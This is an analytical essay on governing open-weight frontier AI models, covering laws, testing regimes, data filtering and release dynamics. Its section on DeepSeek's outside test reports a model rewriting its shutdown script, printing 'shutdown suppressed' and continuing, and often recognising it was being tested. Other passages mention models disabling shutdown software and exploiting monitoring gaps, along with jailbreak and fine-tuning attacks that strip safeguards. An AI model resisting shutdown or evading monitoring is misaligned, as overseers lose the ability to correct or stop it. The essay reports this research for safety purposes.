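Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and trying to override state safety laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Officials became more worried after the announcement. A June executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

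In July the administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026) of the blog Techdirt. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, and OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it also opposed a ban.

No general ban seems to have followed. In October, Amazon began offering Z.AI's GLM-5.3, and Meta published Muse Spark Open. But the US government is now much more involved in releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as effectively a licensing system for advanced models, and reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

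Officials can restrict models without a new law, as they did in June when export restrictions in effect banned Claude Fable 5. Export restrictions are poorly suited to open weights, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has already published. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule on model weights, since withdrawn, also exempted open-weight models.

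### What California and New York require

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer must publish a report on such a model before or when it lets others use or copy it, including by releasing the weights. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The revenue condition applies only to the requirements for large developers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI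 Goes Federal* explains, so a smaller company whose model exceeds the training threshold must still publish the basic report.

A large developer could comply with SB 53 and still publish a model capable of breaking into company networks, if it wrote a framework that allowed the release and followed it. If its framework forbids the release, publishing anyway would break the law. SB 53 therefore makes promises like Meta's enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

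New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations, and the final act largely follows California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But incident reports are less useful for open-weight models, because developers seldom see how people use the models they download.

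### Three bills in Congress

According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report. A company that had sold a model through an API for two weeks would have to report again, with its risk assessments, when it published the weights. Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax have all released or planned to release models this way, with API access first and weights later.

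The Commerce secretary could also suspend a model's release over an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as one incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. One after the other, the two orders could hold back a model for about four and a half months, which is about as long as some estimates of the entire hacking gap.

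The bill counts a model's help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that its model adds nothing if people can already download an equally capable one. The bill weakens this argument by excluding information only if people can find it outside foundation models (general-purpose models like those discussed here). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

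Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is the right time to check a model with open weights.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and the Commerce secretary could block a model. The sponsors also want civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. If the current gap between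 open-weight and closed models holds, open-weight models would have overtaken today's best closed models long before then.

| Proposal | A downloadable model | A foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New report when the weights come out; emergency suspension | Covered if it operates in American interstate or foreign commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Unclear |
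| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests before release; the secretary can block it | Unclear, and evaluators would need the company's cooperation |

Congress could also pass a weaker law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and given AI companies a legal duty of care, but would also have overridden state AI laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that a draft Anthropic circulated in October would arguably have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

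### Where Europe's exemption ends

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements because they already publish much of that information.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights helps people understand the model but doesn't make it less able to help with an attack. The Act's preamble also says that safety measures may be harder to apply after an open release.

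Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Article 55 requires developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delay rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. In September 2026, Constantin still described the limit on the exemption as current law.

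Some open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption anyway because of their licences. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence doesn't count as open source if it restricts companies with more than a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open have revenue limits that probably disqualify them.

The EU's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Developers who sign it have to assess four risks before release: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and release the model only if its risk stays within that limit with a safety margin. Their safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to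 distribute the model. This makes it hard for open-weight developers to rely on training a model to refuse harmful requests. Signatories also send a report to the EU's AI Office, but they don't need its approval to release the model.

Meta refused to sign the Code, and no major Chinese developer was among the original signatories. But the Code may have influenced DeepSeek's December policy, which covers nearly the same four risks and also uses a safety margin.

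The EU AI Act may apply even to models that a company never releases publicly, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains.

### Models that fall below the thresholds

American and European rules both use computing power to decide which models to cover, which favours developers who catch up with the leaders using less of it. Kimi K2.5 kept up with Grok 4, yet Epoch estimates that its training used only 58% of the computing power at which European rules presume a model is covered. That also puts it far below the American threshold, which is higher.

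A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations in training as

6 × active parameters × training tokens

Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time. Training a model with that many active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (42 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) operations, or about 1.0 × 10^25, which is right at the European threshold but only a tenth of the American one. Reinforcement learning and other post-training would add to the total, and developers now use far more compute for these than they used to.

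The European Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the EU threshold. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act lets American officials only raise the 10^26 threshold, not lower it, although training becomes more efficient every year.

### The same model from two companies

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each publish the weights of the same model on Hugging Face. Training took 2 × 10^26 operations, so all the rules cover it. Each company earns $2 billion a year. The Chinese company has no foreign offices but sells API access abroad and collects royalties from American cloud companies. Evaluators then find that the model can shut down hospital networks.

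California could fine the American company if it had broken its own framework. It could sue the Chinese company too, but it would struggle to collect in China. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, either company would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, or $300 million for a month. The EU could fine either one up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $60 million. (For smaller companies the maximum is €15 million, if that is more.)

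These penalties have some force against the Chinese company because an American court may be able to seize the royalties that an American cloud company owes it. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing abroad has much less to lose.

FRONTIER's emergency orders bind a model's developer, so they don't apply to hosting sites like Hugging Face or cloud companies like Together AI, which didn't train the model. The American developer would have to delete its own upload, but an order wouldn't cover anyone else's copy.

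The Commerce Department also has other powers over foreign technology, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. A similar order might stop American cloud providers from offering the Chinese company's model, but courts could block it. They blocked the attempted ban on TikTok in 2020, partly because the law behind such orders protects the exchange of "informational materials". Courts have not yet decided whether model weights qualify. In Europe, the Commission could order either developer to withdraw the model, and the Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to process notices about illegal content.

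| | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Courts can collect them | Courts can mostly reach only money and property abroad |
| An order not to publish | Enforceable | Works if the developer wants to keep selling abroad |
| The developer's upload on Hugging Face | The developer can be made to delete it | May need a separate order to the site |
| American cloud services | The developer can withdraw its own service; other hosts need a separate order | A supply-chain order might stop them |
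| What people can still download | Other users' copies, including on file-sharing networks | The same, plus the developer's uploads to Chinese sites |

Removing the model from the large clouds would still do some good, because criminals who can't afford to run it themselves may depend on a company that hosts it.

### Liability as a deterrent

People harmed by a model can already sue its developer for negligence in American courts. They would have to show that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm, even though a criminal used the model to inflict it. The developer's own safety tests could help them, because a report that rates the model as dangerous shows that the company foresaw the risk. That could discourage developers from testing thoroughly unless the law also requires it.

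The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This applies more clearly to an agent that breaks into a company's network while doing another task than to a model that a criminal downloads and uses to attack a hospital, because the criminal intends the attack.

In the EU, revised product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product, so a person injured by defective software doesn't have to prove negligence. The rules exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may find it hard to claim that exemption.

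Even strict liability can fail to deter a company that could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer $50 million, with a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it wouldn't publish. But if the company is worth only $2 billion, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is then only $20 million, so it would still expect to profit from publishing. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but an insurer would need a way to estimate the probability that the model contributes to an attack.

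### Would restrictions hand the field to China?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious users elsewhere once such models are freely available. He also questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Under such restrictions, American businesses that want open weights would build on Chinese models.

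He is largely right about misuse today. Stronger Chinese models were already public, so blocking Muse Spark Open in October would have protected almost nobody and removed one of the few strong American alternatives.

Congress could restrict an American model only if it would be the most dangerous one anyone can download, and lift the restriction once a comparable model is public. American developers could then match any Chinese release immediately and would lose only the chance to be first. A temporary restriction would also do less to concentrate power in a few companies than a permanent one.

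Such a rule does nothing when a Chinese developer is first, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The US could only influence that release through access to its market, for example by requiring the same tests for every model that American cloud companies host. Moonshot needs those companies' computers and wants royalties from them, so it might accept a delay of a few weeks. If American officials demanded many months, it might publish anyway and look for hosts in other countries.

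## Can developers find the danger and remove it before release?

A developer that tests seriously can find many of a model's dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, but few developers have published evidence of such testing. Removing the abilities is harder. Filtering the training data has worked well for biological knowledge in small models. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, but the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Developers also have to filter the data before training, when they can't yet know how dangerous the model will be.

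### What a test for open release has to cover

Before launching a hosted service, a developer can test the model together with its filters and monitoring, because an attacker has to get past all of them. If the test misses something, the developer can quickly add a filter after launch. Before an open release, the developer has to test the model without those safeguards and estimate what capabilities other people could add by training it further.

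The two kinds of test can give very different results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a set of questions about creating biological threats. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI's staff had trained to comply and to do better at biology beat the experts. The paper criticises earlier open releases for reporting mainly how often the published version refused, since a determined attacker won't use that version.

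Researchers now broadly accept this argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning. Developers have been slower to run them. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues counted only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release, though Thinking Machines describes similar tests for Inkling. DeepSeek's December policy requires testing models without service-side safeguards, but apparently not after further training.

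### The worst version of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study is still the most detailed public example. The company's staff played the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train a finished one further. They trained away the model's refusals. They also trained one version, which could use a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking.

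They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 to see whether either reached the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. They also compared both versions with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to see how much the release would add to what people could already download.

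| Area | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Hacking | Worse on every test that any model could do | Not compared |

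The hacking version trained on 264 exercises but barely improved on the professional-level exercises that staff had held out of training. On simulated company networks, every model failed completely without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss was below the High threshold in both areas, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The staff gave gpt-oss extra training but left the other open-weight models as they were, so the study probably overstated how much danger the release would add. Other choices made gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the biology questions were also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones.

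The larger reservation is that gpt-oss was an easy case. Because it passed, the study doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with a model that failed. Wallace and colleagues expected harder cases. They warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued, and that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out.

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss from July to early August 2025, but it is unclear how much of that delay went into this study. Either way, a developer with OpenAI's resources can apparently test a model this thoroughly while delaying its release by a few weeks. Testing therefore adds little to the gap unless the developer finds something alarming and acts on it.

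### DeepSeek's outside test

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee, agreed in advance, to assess the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 25 November and covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings.

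Concordia compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's own April predecessor. In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia thought it might reduce the knowledge needed for tasks such as troubleshooting lab work. On these results, the release added little to what people could already do, and the model would probably have been in the lowest tier under DeepSeek's new policy.

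The safeguards greatly changed the model's behavior. In one test, Concordia gave the model a task in an environment with a script that would shut it down when it finished. The model rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without DeepSeek's safeguards, and in 12% with them. In one case it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*.

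When Concordia also attacked the model with prompts that adapted to its refusals, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but a downloaded copy of the model lacks them.

The 40% figure is a share of test cases, and Concordia's public summary doesn't include the number of cases or the permissions the model had. In 80% of the runs without guardrails, the model's output contained signs that it had identified the situation as a test. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Reassuring results have the same problem, because a model that can identify tests might behave well in them and badly elsewhere.

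Two other groups have found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In October, a Chinese safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). The American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle (Stan, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, 2026).

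Concordia tested the model through an API, so even its results without guardrails describe the model as DeepSeek trained it. They don't show how much more dangerous a skilled user could make it by training the open weights further. OpenAI tried to measure that extra danger in gpt-oss.

The assessment also came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek put the weights on Hugging Face on 13 August, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), and Concordia published 104 days later. At least some of the testing almost certainly took place after the release, because one of the comparison models, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, didn't launch until 18 August. DeepSeek may have run its own tests before the release, and it can use Concordia's findings to improve the next model.

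Tencent did this in a better order. In November it had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release, Stan reports.

### When testers find the danger in time

Kimi K3 is the best-documented case of outsiders testing a dangerous open-weight model before its release. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, published their joint hacking assessment about four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access. Park (2026) emphasised in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* that the model's safeguards did not stop it from doing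 offensive hacking.

Moonshot published the weights on schedule on 27 July. It could argue for this because Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. But Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so its release made a more capable hacking model available to download.

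The institutes did their part quickly, but there was no rule for what Moonshot should do with the result, and four days would have been a short time to apply one. Governments have also published much less about biology, so a developer has little official assessment of rival models' biological abilities to compare its own model with.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence that a developer can remove a dangerous ability and release the rest of the model. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. Their filter searched documents for suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to judge the ones it flagged. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation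 used for training.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing material into them. The models remained substantially resistant after up to 10,000 training steps, or rounds of adjusting the weights, on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The best methods that developers apply after training provided less than a tenth of that resistance.

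It is unclear how far these results apply to today's models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large as the models in the study. A much larger model may be able to work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in. The attacks were also small compared with the original training, which used about 550 billion tokens. An attacker with a budget like the one OpenAI imagined could do considerably more training.

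O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against a user who doesn't know what to look for and whose model has no search tool, and less against an agent that can search the web.

The results from large models are less encouraging, though they don't test quite the same thing. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without this cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. But halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all the dangerous documents, since a model can often learn a fact from half as many pages. OpenAI also filtered out especially hazardous material, but the comparison doesn't seem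 to isolate that filtering's effect. Meta also filtered the training data for Muse Spark and still rated the model high risk in biology and chemistry.

### Safeguards added after training

Developers would prefer a method that works on a finished model. One candidate is unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Another is training the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, ideally so hard that an attacker would have to repeat much of the original training.

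Developers cannot yet reliably find the danger or remove it. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and researchers have undone leading methods with as few as ten training examples. Even the more durable versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to the Singapore Consensus. Tse and colleagues also mention research on safeguards with mathematical guarantees, but nobody has demonstrated such safeguards on a frontier model.

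| Method | When the developer applies it | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | After the main training | OpenAI reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% in gpt-oss |
| Unlearning | After the main training | Several hundred steps at best |
| Filtering biology data | Before training | Up to 10,000 steps, in small models |
| Removing hacking data from later training | After the base model, before the final model | Reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points; no published test of retraining |

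Judging by its public description, Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open probably belongs in the first row. The title of an October paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), warns against relying too heavily on anything in the other rows. Even if a model seems to have lost the information, a developer has to try retraining it to find out whether the safeguard will last.

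Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable method, but a developer has to choose it before training the base model. If a company discovers dangerous knowledge about pathogens in a finished model, filtering it out would require training a new base model, which might take months. Z.AI skipped that stage with GLM-5.3, as did Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that doesn't want to start again can add weak safeguards or withhold the weights.

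So a developer needs to filter by default, well before a test shows that filtering is needed. This is practical for biology, where filtering takes few resources and most customers won't notice the difference.

### Why hacking is harder to remove

Dangerous biology depends largely on specialised knowledge, much of it in documents that a filter can recognise. A person can usually tell a paper about enhancing a pathogen from a textbook on plant biology, for example. Hacking depends more on understanding how software works and patiently trying things until one succeeds, and a model needs the same abilities to fix a bug.

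OpenAI's study gives some support to this distinction. Extra training made gpt-oss substantially better at biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use a browser, but it made almost no difference in hacking. Most of the hacking version's failures happened because it managed its time badly, used its tools poorly or stopped too soon. A developer that fixes those faults to make a better programming assistant will also make the model better at hacking, even if it has removed every hacking manual from the training data.

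*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found Kimi's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. For the open release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

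That accounts for the difference between scores of 90.5% and 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test. In each task, the model had to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It was given the source code, a short hint and three attempts. The 9.5-point difference somewhat understates the effect, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%.

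That is progress, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. But a criminal who can exploit 81% of such flaws isn't much worse off than one who can exploit 90.5%. A developer that filtered from the beginning might remove more, because Moonshot started from Kimi K3, whose base model had already learned whatever its original training data contained about security.

Removing the data doesn't seem to have reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's programming ability much. By Moonshot AI's own figures, the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test. But removing more data could make the model worse at finding security flaws in its users' own code, and programmers are the customers Moonshot most wants. The model would also be less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review, and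 a model that can't recognise an exploitable flaw is of little use for that.

Beneficial and dangerous uses also overlap in biology. Help with a failed laboratory procedure is useful to both a vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon, so a filter that removed all such help would make the model worse for legitimate scientists. But this overlap is smaller than the one between hacking and programming, and it affects fewer paying customers.

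### A separate gap for each skill

If developers filter out one dangerous skill and publish models with the rest of their abilities, the gap between open and closed models can lengthen for that skill while the general gap stays the same or shrinks. Suppose closed models reach a certain level in both programming and biology in January. An open-weight developer matches them in programming by May and publishes the weights at once, but has filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. The programming gap is four months, while the gap in dangerous biology lasts until someone publishes a model of that level that still has the knowledge.

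Open-weight models already trail closed models by more in some skills than in others. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but was far behind in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). That difference seems unintentional, and much of the hacking gap closed a few months later with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A gap that a developer creates by filtering training data could last longer, as long as the developer repeats the filtering for each new base model.

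Filtering also avoids most of the commercial pressure against withholding, because a company loses very little by releasing a model on time without dangerous biological knowledge. Voluntary restraint by open-weight developers is therefore most plausible in biology. The evidence of rapidly growing danger is strongest for hacking, where a developer that wants to withhold the ability may have to withhold the whole model.

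Evaluators would need to test downloaded models after further training, with and without web access, to tell whether a longer biology gap had appeared. A filtered model might trail by a year without web access but by much less when it can look things up.

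## If some developers hold back, does the gap grow?

The gap grows only if the developers that hold back include the one that would otherwise publish first, because someone who wants a dangerous model can download it from any developer that releases one. A few companies could lengthen the gap by some months if they agreed to wait, since only a handful are close to the frontier at any one time. Such an agreement would get harder to sustain over time because reaching a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper.

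### The earliest release sets the gap

Each open-weight developer has its own catch-up time and withholding time for a given level of capability. The gap is the smallest sum of the two among all developers:

gap = min (catch-up time + withholding time)

Suppose developer A matches a closed model after 4 months and waits another 12 before publishing its weights, B matches it after 6 months and waits another 6, and C matches it after 9 months and publishes immediately.

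| Developer | Catch-up time | Withholding time | Month when weights appear | If A doubles its wait | If C waits 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 16 | 28 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| **Gap** | | | **9** | **9** | **12** |

C is the slowest of the three developers, but it determines the gap because it publishes without waiting. If A doubles its wait, the average wait rises from 6 months to 10, but the gap stays at 9. If C waits six months instead, the gap grows by only three months, because B publishes in month 12.

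A's caution may still matter for later models. Developers build on each other's published weights, so C may have caught up in 9 months partly because A published its previous model. If A stops publishing, C might need 11 months next time.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rough example of how much one company can lengthen the gap by holding back. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, the next open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 at hacking might have been MiniMax's M4, whose weights were due a few weeks after its December launch. Withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro forever would then have lengthened the hacking gap by perhaps two months, or by more if MiniMax actually removes M4's most dangerous abilities.

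The number of developers matters more because nobody knows release dates in advance. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the time until an attacker gets a substitute for a withheld model as random, with a constant rate for each route. The rates of independent routes add up. Suppose each of five developers would take 30 months on average to publish a substitute. The first substitute would appear after 6 months on average. If one developer permanently withholds its models, that average rises to 7.5 months. With two developers still publishing it is 15 months, and with one it is 30. Most of the added delay comes when the last few developers also withhold.

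### When careful developers disagree

Even developers that care only about the public good will sometimes publish a model they shouldn't, and the risk grows with the number of developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value with random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when nobody is biased. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia for sport in 1859, as many other people could have done.

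If each of n developers independently judges a harmful release acceptable with probability p, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1, a single developer publishes 10% of the time, but there is a 41% chance that at least one of five does. If the same five face three such decisions, the chance of at least one harmful release is 79%. To lower the group's risk on each decision to 10%, every developer would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

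The 41% assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same test results and read them in the same way, they would make the same decision and the chance would fall to 10%, although all five might publish when they were wrong. A joint assessment by government institutes could therefore reduce the risk even if it were no more accurate than each company's own tests. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence, and that the evidence itself can be dangerous to share. A detailed account of how a model designed a pathogen would be an example.

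Shared incentives have the opposite effect. If competition makes every developer more willing to overlook a risk and p rises to 0.3, the chance of a release rises to 83%. A company may also publish a model that it knows to be harmful on balance, because it gets the revenue and other people suffer most of the harm, and better information doesn't solve that problem.

A well-meaning developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Before it publishes a model, it can ask why companies with similar models haven't published theirs, and treat their restraint as evidence that publishing may be harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate of the value of acting should be before it acts, in a simple case where the true value and the errors in the estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero.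 With two agents, each should require at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

The same mathematics is reassuring when a release is beneficial, since one overcautious company can't keep a useful model from the public. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. That may well be right for open-weight models so far. The harms that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never occurred, and many people have benefited from later releases. The argument is weaker for models that could help someone start a pandemic, because the harm from a single mistaken release could outweigh all those benefits and nobody could take the weights back.

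### Small steps that add up

A developer that wants to publish can argue that its model adds little to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for assessing this marginal risk. An analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions.

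Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but a great deal in fake sexual images of real people. They did the hacking analysis in February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so the analysis needs to be redone.

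The marginal-risk argument is sound for a single release decision. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects almost nobody. The argument has a problem over a series of releases, because each one adds to what is already available and so lowers the measured marginal risk of the next.

Suppose evaluators score models on how dangerous they are, and the best open-weight model starts at 55. Every developer follows a rule that a new release may score at most 5 points above the best model already available.

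| Release | Score | Added to the best open model | Added since the start | Allowed by the 5-point rule | Allowed by a fixed limit of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 60 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| B's first | 65 | 5 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| C's first | 70 | 5 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| A's second | 75 | 5 | 20 | Yes | No |
| B's second | 80 | 5 | 25 | Yes | No |

The post *marginal risk is bs* argues that developers who all follow the rule still end up, through small increases in risk, with a model that the rule would have forbidden as a single step. It adds that the total risk rises faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each raise it by 1% a month, it rises by about 10% a month.

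When several companies release models at the same time, each release can also look almost harmless. Suppose three similar models come out together, and each independently has a 70% chance of leading to a serious attack. The chance of at least one attack is about 97%. With only two of the models it would still be 91%, so each developer can truthfully say that its release adds only about 6 percentage points.

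A model can also add risk by being cheaper to run, even if it scores no higher than its rivals. Commey cites an AISI estimate that a long simulated network attack costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, a small fraction of what it costs with GLM-5.2.

### How company rules let the ratchet in

In 2025, Meta counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This condition allowed companies to loosen their standards in response to one another, because two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model to argue that its own was not unique. Meta has since narrowed the role of that condition.

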